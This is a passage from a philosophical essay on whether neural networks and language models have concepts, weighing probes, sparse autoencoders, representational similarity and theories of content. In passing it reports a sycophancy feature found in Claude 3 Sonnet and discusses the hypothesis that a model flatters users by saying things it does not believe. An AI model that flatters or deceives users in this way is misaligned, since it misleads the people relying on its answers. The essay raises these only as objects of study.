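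These three have different properties and take part in different processes, so Machery concluded that discoveries about one do not carry over to the others, and he recommended that psychologists drop the word "concept". His result does not directly refute Fodor or Evans, because he held that philosophers use the word for something else, whatever allows people to have thoughts about a thing at all.

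One reply is that the three are parts of a single concept. Another is to treat concepts as functional kinds, as the chapter in *Cognitive Ontology* does. Pendulum and quartz clocks have little in common inside, but both are clocks, and we can explain why people buy them without mentioning their mechanisms. But this second reply gives up some of the predictive power that made natural kinds attractive. Someone who knows only that a network has a concept could not predict how it will fail, just as someone who knows only that an object is a clock cannot predict how it will behave in a magnetic field.

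Machery's result also matters for probes. A probe for "bird" could score well because the network stores something like an average bird, or because it has memorised many sentences about robins and sparrows. Otsuka points out that different theories of concepts correspond to different mathematical structures. Similarity-based theories fit distances in a vector space, while the classical theory, which takes a concept to consist of defining attributes, fits a hierarchy of more and less general terms. A researcher who looks only for directions in activation space may therefore find one sort of knowledge and miss another in the same network.

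### Content as what explains success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea uses a related method for the content of representations. He starts with systems that scientists already explain by appeal to representations, and asks what the contents would have to be for those explanations to work. He first identifies the system's task, which is an outcome that the system achieves across a range of circumstances and tends to achieve because of a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback. An internal state usually correlates with many conditions, and its content is the one whose correlation with the state explains how the system performs the task. Shea also allows content based on a match in structure, as with a map.

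Suppose a state in a language model correlates with both coffee and breakfast. If the state also helps the model continue sentences about growing and exporting coffee, its correlation with breakfast does not explain that success. To decide whether the state represents the drink or the word "coffee", researchers would need sentences that involve one without the other. The Llama feature that was active on "coffin" is easier to interpret, because its correlation with the letters "coff" explains its effect on the output better than its correlation with the drink does.

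Harding lets the researcher choose the task, whereas Shea ties it to the system's history. This makes it a matter of fact whether a state misrepresents something, at least if the history is clear enough. But a language model's most obvious task is to predict the next word, and information about coffee may help with this in the same way as information about how people write about coffee. Shea's theory also concerns representations in general, so a state could have the content "coffee" and still lack whatever makes a representation a concept, such as the ability to combine with others in thought.

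### Concepts as positions in a space

Paul Churchland proposed treating concepts as positions in a space, and held that neural networks had already shown what concepts are. He argued that, for a network, learning a concept means dividing up the space of possible activations. One of his examples was a network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. After training, mine echoes produced activations in one part of the space and rock echoes in another, with typical examples near the middle of each part. On this view, a concept's content comes from its position relative to other concepts.

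Fodor's example of two people who disagree about Nixon is part of a dilemma that he and Ernest Lepore posed for Churchland in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) and later papers. If the dimensions of a network's space are what its units stand for, such as crookedness, two networks can have the same space, but only because their dimensions already share a content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. If the dimensions are the units themselves, networks with different units have different spaces. They then have no positions in common, so the networks can never share a concept.

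The argument about units is the more vulnerable, because it assumes that we must match the dimensions before we can compare the positions. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances within each network does not require this. They gave both networks the same inputs, listed the distances between every pair of activations in each, and calculated how closely the two lists agree. If dᵢ is the distance for the i-th pair in the first network and eᵢ is the distance for the same pair in the second, the similarity is the correlation

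r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² · Σ(eᵢ − ē)²]

where d̄ and ē are the average distances. It is 1 when the distances in one network rise exactly in line with those in the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

For example, take a network with two hidden units and a network with three:

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Tea | (0, 3) | (3, 6, 6) |
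| Piano | (4, 0) | (8, 4, −8) |

No unit in one network matches a unit in the other. But the distances between espresso and tea, espresso and piano, and tea and piano are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 9, 12 and 15 in the second, so the correlation (r) between the two sets of distances is exactly 1.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into categories, giving different networks the measurements of each sample in different formats. The networks' hidden layers arranged the samples in similar ways even when the input formats and the numbers of hidden units differed. This counters the claim that networks with different units have no comparable representations.

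It is less clear that the result supports Churchland's theory of content. To pair up the distances, Laakso and Cottrell had to know which activation in each network came from the same colour sample. They did not have to assume that the activations had the same content, so they avoided the circularity that Fodor and Lepore described, but they did rely on the link between activations and the outside world. If the colours formed an evenly spaced circle and one network exchanged the state for each colour with the state for its opposite, the distances alone would not reveal the exchange, but showing both networks something red would. Fodor held that representations get their content from what causes them, so he could accept the experiment and say that the distances show only that the networks organise this content alike.

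### Whether models are converging

Laakso and Cottrell trained all their networks on the same small task. A much bolder claim is that today's large models come to resemble each other even when their designs and kinds of data differ. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared models trained on images with models trained on text. For captioned pictures, they checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in an image model were the same items as its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more closely with the image models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With ten neighbours from about a thousand items, chance agreement would be about 0.01, so the score is well above chance but falls far short of a shared set of concepts.

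In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that some of the similarity scores used as evidence of convergence rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but some overlap in which items are neighbours remained. The present evidence therefore favours the modest claim that models trained on different kinds of data represent some of the same items as close together. Overlap between two language models is weaker evidence of shared concepts, because they may have been trained on much the same text.

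### Holism after sparse autoencoders

Neighbours are also central to a recent defence of holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on its relations to other expressions. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers what picture of meaning is built into language models, without claiming that their success proves it right. Fodor and Lepore had asked which space to use when two words are close together in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod replies, drawing on earlier work with colleagues, that no single space defines a word's meaning. Each space represents a network of relations between words, and a word's role in two spaces is similar to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

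Sparse autoencoders suggest instead that a word gets its meaning from a combination of features. Perhaps a model represents "king" by adding up features for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and the nearness of "king" to "queen" is only a by-product. Grindrod first replies that features are not parts of a word's meaning just because the word's representation can be rebuilt from them. One could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and recombine the strips to make many of the words again, but one would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

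People can often interpret features, unlike strips of paper, so Grindrod also looks at what features respond to. When a small model read the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features accounted for nearly all the activity. One responded to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", and the other two roughly to first-person contexts and to verbs about the body. The "grow" feature alone carried most of the meaning, while the rest mainly reflected the word's form and surroundings. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included ones for references to salt, air conditioning systems and aviation regulations, which are unlikely to be parts of other words' meanings.

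Grindrod adds one of Fodor's arguments against definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, it should be possible to remove "coloured" and keep the remainder. But nothing could have the remainder without being coloured, so "coloured" adds nothing to the definition. Treating features as parts of a definition raises a further difficulty, since a model can activate them to different degrees, and it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal. Grindrod does not treat this objection as decisive. He also notes that features might answer Quine by supplying empirical grounds for separating what a word means from what people know about the thing it refers to.

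Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items on the same level as words, and can join them in the network of relations. But a network of relations needs separate items, and between any two directions there are infinitely many others. Grindrod answers that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible, but it is an intuition about meaning, not a finding about the model. The intuition also seems wrong for some domains, such as colour, where purple lies between red and blue. Grindrod allows that some kinds of meaning are continuous.

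His objections count against treating features as the atoms of meaning, but they give less support to holism. A language model wrote the labels in his sample, and such labels can be badly wrong. Nearest neighbours can also mislead, since "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and can be close neighbours despite having opposite meanings. A holist would have to say what other relations separate them, and how many neighbours two models must share before they share a concept. Fodor and Lepore could reasonably ask what makes one number right.

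### How much theory the evidence needs

Researchers who take this empirical approach disagree about whether to define "concept" or "meaning" before interpreting the results. Ellie Pavlick devised the tests of Fodor's conditions with Lovering. In *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, a 2024 interview in Quanta Magazine, she says she looks for an internal structure with a causal role, connected to certain inputs and outputs and not to others. She thinks that once researchers have a precise account of the behaviour they wanted to explain, it hardly matters whether they call the structure a meaning or a representation.

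One of her examples is a single vector that makes a model produce "Paris" when added to a question about France and "Warsaw" when added to one about Poland. This is evidence that the model applies one operation to many countries rather than memorising each capital separately. In another experiment, her group told a model that colour words stood for the wrong numerical colour codes, all shifted in the same way. The model could give the shifted code for a colour it was asked about, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to each other and had not simply memorised the usual codes.

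Pavlick comes close to Quine's radical reading, since she would let a description of the mechanism largely replace the original question. But she does not adopt that reading fully, because she says her group decided at the start that meaning involves concepts, a theoretical commitment that she acknowledges not everyone makes. Without a commitment of this kind, it would be hard to explain why a vector for capital cities is more relevant to meaning than a vector for commas.

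In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that findings about a model's mechanisms undermine the view that it merely imitates patterns in text, but only when combined with an account of what understanding is. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of one thing. At the next level, it connects facts about the world. At the highest level, it finds a principle that unifies many facts.

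Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the conceptual level with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, which shows sensitivity. Its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present, which makes it less likely to be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature in producing its output.

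The intervention shows that the feature can affect the output, but an intervention that strong is poor evidence of what the feature does in normal use. Beckmann and Queloz also cite philosophical work on what else a representation needs, including that the system exploit it in a way that explains success at its task, which is close to Shea's condition. Researchers can thus use Beckmann and Queloz's theory of understanding to decide which further results to look for, such as whether turning the feature off makes the model worse at questions about the bridge without affecting its other answers.

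Williams and colleagues describe a case in which philosophers' criteria led to better experiments. In some early studies, researchers claimed to have found a model's beliefs because their probes could distinguish true statements from false ones. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes generalised badly, and argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to guide appropriate behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new data sets and intervened on the model's activations to meet these objections. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed that a state can meet the criteria for belief to varying degrees.

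Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and researchers can likewise divide up a network in different ways for different purposes. Taken to the extreme, this view fits poorly with Kornblith's picture, because the rock collector expects the stones themselves to determine which of them belong together. A naturalist can accept several levels as long as the choice of purpose does not also determine what researchers find. Dictionary learning depended more on choices in one respect, because its features varied with the random seed.

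### Kim's objection that naturalism leaves out justification

Jaegwon Kim argued in 1988 that Quine had replaced epistemology with a different subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection, calling a belief justified evaluates it, whereas psychology only describes causes and effects. Stimulation of the retina may cause a belief without being a good reason for it. Kim said that an inquiry that gives up the notion of a good reason no longer has anything to do with epistemology.

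The philosopher Peter Hacker similarly argues in *Passing by the Naturalistic Turn* (2006) that an account of the causes of knowledge does not explain what entitles anyone to claim it. In his view, the failure of Carnap's programme should have led Quine to question its aims, because the theory of knowledge had always had problems other than deriving science from experience.

For concepts, the corresponding worry is about correctness. Someone who applies the concept of a cat to a fox has made a mistake, but a full description of how foxes cause a "cat" state in a network might not show that the state is incorrect.

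Quine replied in 1986 that he had not abandoned norms. He regarded normative epistemology as a kind of engineering, which tells people how to reach the truth or make good predictions if that is what they want. This covers advice about means but does not explain what makes a belief justified. Cooperative naturalists have an easier answer, since they never proposed to drop the notion of justification. Kim also accepted that whether a belief is justified must depend on descriptive facts about it, so his objection to ignoring justification still allows naturalists to look for those facts.

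Beckmann and Queloz mention two naturalistic accounts of how a system can apply a concept correctly or incorrectly. On the first, it is enough that people can assess how the system applies the concept, as they constantly do with language models. On the second, an internal state has a standard of correctness if it has the function of representing something. Training can give a state this function because, like natural selection, it keeps some states for their effects.

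The second answer gives a network its own standards, but they may be the wrong ones. Suppose that people usually call spiders insects in the texts used to train a model. Training will reward a state that leads the model to predict "insect" in sentences about spiders. If the state's function is to help predict text, it is working properly, even though the model has misapplied the concept of an insect by the ordinary standard. A naturalist could argue that the state has the narrower function of tracking insects. To support this, she would have to show that training kept the state because it tracks insects, and not just because it tracks what people say about them.

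### Whether the clear cases beg the question

To collect clear cases of concepts, a researcher must already have some idea of what a concept is. Critics can therefore say that the naturalist also relies on reflection, but does so at the start, where it goes unnoticed. Hacker would add that science cannot tell us what it means to say that a concept exists, because scientists must know this before they can look for one. His example is "red is more like orange than like yellow", which he regards as true independently of experiment. If a network's activations for red things were closer to those for yellow things than to those for orange things, he would not conclude that we had been wrong about the colours.

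Mark Kaplan used the point to argue that the naturalists' case against relying on intuition defeats itself, because readers seem to have no way to judge it except by intuitions about what makes an argument good.

Kornblith replies that the initial idea only has to pick out a sample, and can be wrong about what the sample has in common. People once counted whales as fish, but their idea of a fish was good enough to start the research that corrected it. The same reply applies to Kaplan's charge, since a naturalist can use intuitions as fallible evidence. The naturalist denies only that reflection makes a criterion immune to later findings.

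This is a good reply if researchers start with roughly the same sample, but with concepts they often do not. Davidson would exclude infants, developmental psychologists would include them, and an interpretability researcher might include any network that passes a causal test. Each could follow Kornblith's method and find something that unites their own cases. Machery's work suggests that even an agreed sample of human cases may divide into several kinds. The method can correct a prior idea of concepts only if enough of the clear cases stay fixed while the definition changes.

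### Whether human cases are the wrong sample

Almost all the clear cases of having concepts are human, and people may have concepts in a peculiarly human way. They learn most of their early concepts from things they can see and touch, they forget, and they can attend to only a few things at once. Someone who had examined only birds might conclude that flight requires feathers. If we build human peculiarities into the definition of a concept in the same way, a network will fail to meet it because it lacks traits that having concepts doesn't require.

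Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run many mechanisms side by side. Within one model, a simple rule or a memorised phrase may produce one answer while a mechanism that captures a general principle produces another. They regard this as a difference from human cognition, but Machery's findings make the contrast less sharp, because people also seem to use several kinds of knowledge about the same category. If people can have a concept while relying on mixed mechanisms, then mixed mechanisms alone don't show that a network lacks it.

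A naturalist can reply to the objection by widening the sample, as Kornblith did when he drew on research about animals. Such research helps show which features of human concepts depend on language. Neural networks could help with other features, since researchers can train them without vision or with restricted memory and see which abilities survive. But networks should be test cases rather than part of the original sample. If we count language models among the clear cases of having concepts, whatever the cases have in common will be something language models have, and we can no longer use the investigation to find out whether they have concepts.

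Studying networks alongside people might show that both recombine information, draw inferences and correct errors for the same general reason, despite their different mechanisms. That would support attributing concepts to the networks, just as the discovery that bats fly supports dropping feathers from the definition of flight. If the networks' successes had a different explanation, the naturalist would have grounds for treating their internal states as something other than concepts, even if the networks gave all the same answers as people.

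## What stays in dispute when the measurements are agreed

Further studies could show whether people, animals and networks succeed at tasks for the same reasons. Researchers might agree on the results and still disagree about which of the three have concepts. We can find out which disagreements depend on missing evidence by imagining a network for which we have all the evidence.

### A model with nothing left to measure

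Suppose researchers have finished studying a language model that learned from text alone. They know the result of every probe, every intervention and every test on new inputs, and they have a full record of its training. They all accept these facts:

- One direction in a middle layer, the coffee state, is active for passages about coffee in every language the model handles, even if they never name the drink. It is inactive for tea, mugs, coffins and coffee tables.
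- Removing the state makes the model worse at questions about coffee and changes nothing in passages where the state was inactive.
- The model can combine coffee with almost every predicate it uses, and one mechanism produces inferences such as the one from "she spilled her coffee" to "she spilled a drink". It fails with three predicates that it applies correctly to other drinks.
- The state is also active for a hot drink made from chicory root, which many of the training texts call coffee.
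- The model's answers about coffee are consistent within a conversation, but some of them change between conversations with the wording of the question.

People who accept all these measurements can't make different predictions about this model, but they might about one that nobody has measured. If their dispute would lead them to do so, evidence can still bear on it. Otherwise they disagree about something else, such as the meaning of a word or what we ought to value.

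According to Dennett's interpretivism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, so its internal workings do not directly matter. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, the system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

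In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German and finds a pattern in the brain of someone who doesn't, which occurs whenever that person sees a German verb. Goedecke uses the case to warn against trusting powerful probes. An interpretivist would refuse to credit the person who doesn't know German with the concept of a German verb, because doing so wouldn't help us predict anything she does.

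The table applies each writer's criteria to the imagined model. Its entries are inferences from their published views, since none of the six has judged this case.

| Criteria | Does the model have the concept of coffee? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes, if the state's content is coffee | The state has effects and combines with others, but it might stand for coffee words |
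| Evans | Yes on a weak version of the Generality Constraint, no on a strict one | The three predicates that fail |
| Davidson | Probably not | Whether exchanging text counts as communication about a shared world |
| Freiesleben | It represents the concept | The state is active for coffee and has the right role in predictions |
| Harding | The state represents coffee, which leaves concept possession open | Information, use and possible error, relative to a chosen task |
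| Dennett | Yes, at least within a conversation | Whether beliefs about coffee best explain the model's answers |

Some of these disagreements lead to different predictions about other systems. Fodor would expect any system that handles coffee this well to have a recurring inner state for it, whereas Dennett's view allows a system to behave equally well without one. If researchers found a system that did so without the state, Fodor would have more to explain than Dennett. A strict and a lenient follower of Evans, however, could make the same predictions about every future network and still disagree about whether three failures are too many.

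### Coffee, or contexts where coffee words occur

Fodor's verdict depends on what the state stands for, and Quine gave a reason to doubt that complete measurements would settle this. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might refer to one of those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she must decide which of the speakers' expressions means "the same". If she translated that expression differently, a different translation of "gavagai" could fit the same answers.

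Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact makes one of them correct. He thought this went beyond the usual situation in science, where the evidence may leave several theories open but at most one is true. In his view, the choice between translations would stay open even if we knew all the physical facts. We can apply this claim to the imagined model, because all its physical facts are known.

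Take two readings of the coffee state, "coffee" and "contexts where coffee words occur". New inputs can do a great deal to separate them:

1. If the state literally tracked contexts with coffee words, it would be active for coffee tables and inactive when a passage describes someone brewing the drink without naming it. The agreed facts rule this out.
2. A defender of the second reading could say that the state tracks contexts where coffee words are likely to come next. Researchers could then use a story whose narrator has sworn never to name the drink. If the state stays active while the model gives every coffee word a probability near zero, this version fails too.
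3. The defender might retreat to contexts that one could correctly describe with coffee words. But whether that description is correct depends on whether the context involves coffee, so this reading hardly differs from "coffee".

Real experiments have done some of this narrowing. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. They also carried information about possible futures beyond the next symbol, so "the next symbol" is too narrow a description of what they represent. Someone could still say that the activations represent the whole future course of the symbols rather than the process that produces them.

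Fodor's own theory of content makes the choice harder. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a concept stands for zebras if zebras cause it in a lawlike way and its other causes depend on that connection. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. In the imagined model, coffee's effect on the state seems to depend on the effect of texts, since coffee affects the model only through texts, and the texts would activate the state even if the drink were fictional. By this rule, the state seems to stand for coffee words.

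A similar argument would show that people's concept of coffee stands for patterns of light and smell, since we perceive coffee only through those. The natural reply is that many different sights and smells lead us to think of coffee, and coffee connects them. The same reply can be made for a network state that responds to many words and descriptions in many languages. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise accept that a long causal chain, from cats to texts about cats to activations, may be enough for reference.

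Two kinds of rival interpretation fit all possible inputs. Quine's kind includes "attached portions of coffee" as a rival to "coffee", since no passage can involve coffee without involving portions of it. The other kind depends on the world outside the text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where people use the word "water" for a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. A model trained on their texts could have the same activations as one trained on ours and yet represent something different. Chalmers suggests including the environment among the facts that interpreters use, or settling for content that depends only on the system, such as "the clear liquid around here". He finds it hard to say whether language models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world,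 but thinks models can represent at least the world's structure.

A scientist could reasonably regard this as ordinary underdetermination. Researchers can test the rivals they worry about, such as "coffee words", and can prefer "coffee" to "attached portions of coffee" because it explains the model's success more simply. Quine's followers would answer that simplicity can help us find the true physical theory only if there is one. Since the physical facts about the model are all settled, a preference for "coffee" may reflect only how we like to describe things.

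Each side is right about some of the competing interpretations. Tests can largely settle whether the state tracks coffee or words about coffee, but not whether it stands for coffee or attached portions of coffee. Choosing between the last two wouldn't change anyone's predictions about another system. Quine's argument also applies to human speakers, so it gives no reason to deny a network a concept that we would attribute to a person.

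### Whose standard makes a state wrong

The coffee state is active for the chicory drink, and the parties might disagree about whether this is a mistake. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, explains why correlations can't settle such disagreements. Suppose an activation normally occurs when a picture shows a horse, but also occurs for a cow at night. If the activation means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse or cow at night", and it is correct for the cow. By the same reasoning, the coffee state means "coffee or chicory drink", and its activation is never a mistake.

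The dialogue looks for a standard in biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, an activation might have the function of indicating horses if training shaped it to do that. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this idea to language models. Training moves the weights directly towards fewer errors, whereas natural selection works on random changes, but they argue that each process supplies a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

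From a user's point of view, however, training supplies the wrong goal for the chicory drink, as it does for the spiders that people call insects. In Harding's correction test, researchers turn down the coffee state in passages about the drink and check whether the output improves. Suppose the model gets worse at predicting the next word, because its training texts often call the drink coffee, but answers more questions correctly about whether the drink contains caffeine, which chicory does not. The edit would then have introduced an error by the standard of the training objective and removed one by the user's standard. Even if everyone accepted both results, they would still not know whether the original state was wrong.

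Philosophers who want to explain content in natural terms hope for a standard of error that belongs to the system itself. The dialogue compares a language model with Wikipedia, where a false statement misrepresents something only because readers understand it as a claim. One candidate for an internal standard is consistency with the model's other representations. Suppose the model also represents coffee as coming from the seeds of the coffee plant and the chicory drink as coming from a root. If it withdraws its claim about caffeine when a prompt brings these facts together, its coffee state conflicts with information it already had. But inconsistency alone doesn't show which of the conflicting states is mistaken, and a model with no information about chicory would have made no mistake by this standard.

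One commenter on the dialogue argues that nothing remains to be settled once we know a system's predictions. On this view, an activation is mistaken if it leads the observer to predict badly. Someone who confidently expects a horse is wrong if she sees a cow when the light comes on. But if she thought brown fur and black-and-white spots equally likely, her state may have meant "horse or cow at night". This is the best argument for treating error as an empirical matter. We can also investigate which effects of a state explain why training preserved it, although the history may be hard to reconstruct.

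But the commenter's answer works for the horse only because we already know which predictions matter. The model predicts words well and caffeine badly, and the proposal includes no rule for choosing which of these predictions determines whether the state is wrong. Observing what a state does can't by itself establish what it should do, so part of this dispute is philosophical even with complete measurements. Researchers can avoid much of it by saying which standard they are using, since the same state can be correct by the training objective and wrong by the user's standard. They would still disagree about whether a state needs a standard of its own to count as a representation, but that disagreement would not lead them to expect different behaviour from any future model.

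### When a proxy does the work of a concept

Even if everyone agreed on the state's content and on a standard of error, someone could still argue that the state only functions like a concept without being one. Boge (2024) takes this view of present-day networks in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. He defines a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, as something that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in the set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it.

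Boge gives two reasons to be cautious about attributing actual concepts to networks. First, a person can imagine a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides and see that its angles must add up to a constant, but there is little evidence that networks have conscious experience of this kind. The second reason concerns what he calls semantic plasticity. A student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", then enrich the concept by connecting it with many others. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed loss can do the same.

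Boge's examples come from image generation and physics. Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that matched trees, and the more of these they switched off, the fewer trees the network drew. Other units produced artefacts such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a network which treats both beds and smudges as typical elements of bedrooms has learned correlations between pixels, not what a bed is. When Chang and colleagues removed the information about a new particle's mass from simulated collision data, their network did no better than guessing. The network evidently relied on that information, but Boge thinks it had no conception of particles that scatter and decay, and so no real concept of their mass.

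The physics example is more convincing than the smudges. A unit that causes smudges might reflect a fault in how the network draws, rather than in what it has learned about bedrooms. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching such units off, which suggests that the network could draw bedrooms without those units. A network that recognises a particle's mass but can't connect it with anything else about particles has a more serious limitation.

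Boge also considers whether networks have concepts alien to us. This might explain why adding a little noise to a picture of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon, with even greater confidence. Boge compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. We would not explain the officer's failure by saying that he has alien concepts.

The comparison leaves open which failures show that someone has only a proxy for a concept. Many people who have the concept of coffee might mistake the chicory drink for coffee, and the participants in Lovering and Pavlick's study misclassified over a third of the pictures although they knew what ovals were. If any failure were enough, people would have few concepts. Boge therefore needs failures that reveal missing connections, such as being unable to infer that a cup of coffee contains a liquid. The imagined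 model has few such gaps.

On this reading, to call something a proxy is largely to predict that the system will break down in a characteristic way outside familiar tasks. Two researchers who disagree about whether something is a proxy should expect different results from a new network, so they can test the claim. The claim about plasticity is testable too. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that language models can adjust to examples and corrections in a prompt without changing their weights, although they do not carry what they learned into the next conversation. Boge himself says that attributing concepts to networks may become much more defensible when the networks handle several kinds of input.

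Suppose that a later model has no such failures. Its coffee state is then no longer a proxy by Boge's definition. Someone might still deny that it is a concept because the model is not conscious, even though the lack of consciousness makes no difference to any task. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether playing the right role is enough to make a state a concept. Playing the right role is enough to make something a clock, whatever its mechanism, but a sweetener that tasted exactly like sugar in every recipe still wouldn't be sugar. More tests on the model would not show whether concepts are like clocks or sugar in this respect. Psychologists explain behaviour by concepts, which gives some support to the comparison with clocks, but a philosopher who thinks that all representation depends on consciousness would not accept that practice as authoritative.

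### Whether a concept needs a thinker

Evans, Davidson and Fodor all tie concepts to thinking. If having the concept of coffee means being able to think about coffee, it involves more than an active coffee state. Thinking about coffee includes believing that it is cold, wanting some, or supposing that it has run out. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards something that could be true or false.

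Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify attitudes as well as concepts. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole proposition, the model could hold it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. He also questions whether finding a feature shows that a model has the corresponding concept. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. People can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, so the feature might correspond to a behavioural tendency instead of a concept.

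Some experiments go beyond single concepts. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name belongs with which country. Researchers could use the activations alone to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations for a square, the network's moves suited the altered board. Chalmers takes this to support the claim that the network has attitudes about the state of the board.

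Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. These also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. The imagined model is unstable too, since some of its answers about coffee change with the wording of the question.

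They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. These explanations predict different behavior. If the model wants to please, its answers should shift with what the user seems to want to hear, even when the questions are worded the same way. Measurements could show whether they do, so this part of the dispute is empirical.

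Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents divide a task into smaller goals, test what they have written and revise their plans when something fails. Beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user would naturally explain this behavior. But the goals come from users' prompts, and these agents begin each session without memories of earlier ones. Research on how stable these patterns are could strengthen or weaken the case for attributing beliefs and desires to the agents.

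The harder dispute is between interpretivists and representationalists such as Fodor, who hold that a belief must be an inner state with the right content and causal role. An enormous look-up table could, in principle, give the same answers as the measured model in every conversation. A representationalist would deny that the table has beliefs about coffee, while an interpretivist who considers only behaviour would have to treat the table and the model alike. They would agree on everything the table will do and how it does it, but disagree about what "belief" requires, or about whether behaviour or its causes should matter when we classify minds.

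Researchers who don't want to wait for an answer can follow Chalmers's suggestion and stipulate a broader notion, that of generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat can have such attitudes, because it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. The broader notion is useful for predicting and explaining what AI systems do, but it does not satisfy someone who thinks that only genuine thinkers have concepts. Chalmers recognises a separate project of finding out whether AI systems have genuine mental states. He expects some disputes within that project to be partly verbal, because several notions are close to what we ordinarily mean by "belief".

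### Choosing a notion, and noticing when only a word is at stake

The same may be true of "concept". If so, we have to decide which notion to use. Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) describes a method for such decisions, which he called explication. A precise replacement for a vague notion should be similar enough to the original, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. By "fruitful" he meant useful for stating many general laws. Temperature, for example, is a precise replacement for our everyday notion of warmth. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, although their temperatures are equal. Scientists accept this departure from everyday judgement because temperature occurs in so many laws.

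On the thinnest notion of a concept, a state counts as the concept of coffee if it is active for coffee and plays the right part in the model's predictions. The imagined model clearly meets this standard, which is enough for detecting or editing what a model is processing. A richer notion, which the model comes close to satisfying, also requires recombination and inference. It would be more useful for predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar sentences. The most demanding notion requires a thinker with beliefs and desires. It could matter for ethics because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, one important account explains harm in terms of the satisfaction of desires.

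If only one of these notions let us state reliable laws about people, animals and networks, that would be a scientific reason to adopt it. Carnap's example of temperature gives some reason to hope for this, since measurements and laws showed how fruitful that concept was. But "concept" may serve several purposes, as the three notions do here, and we can't determine by measurement which purpose should have priority. The philosopher P. F. Strawson also objected to Carnap that a precise replacement doesn't answer questions about the original notion. A new definition of "concept" won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model really thinks about coffee.

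*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) gives a test for whether such a person still has a substantive question. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state something they still disagree about. If they can't, and they weren't arguing about how people use the word, the dispute was probably verbal.

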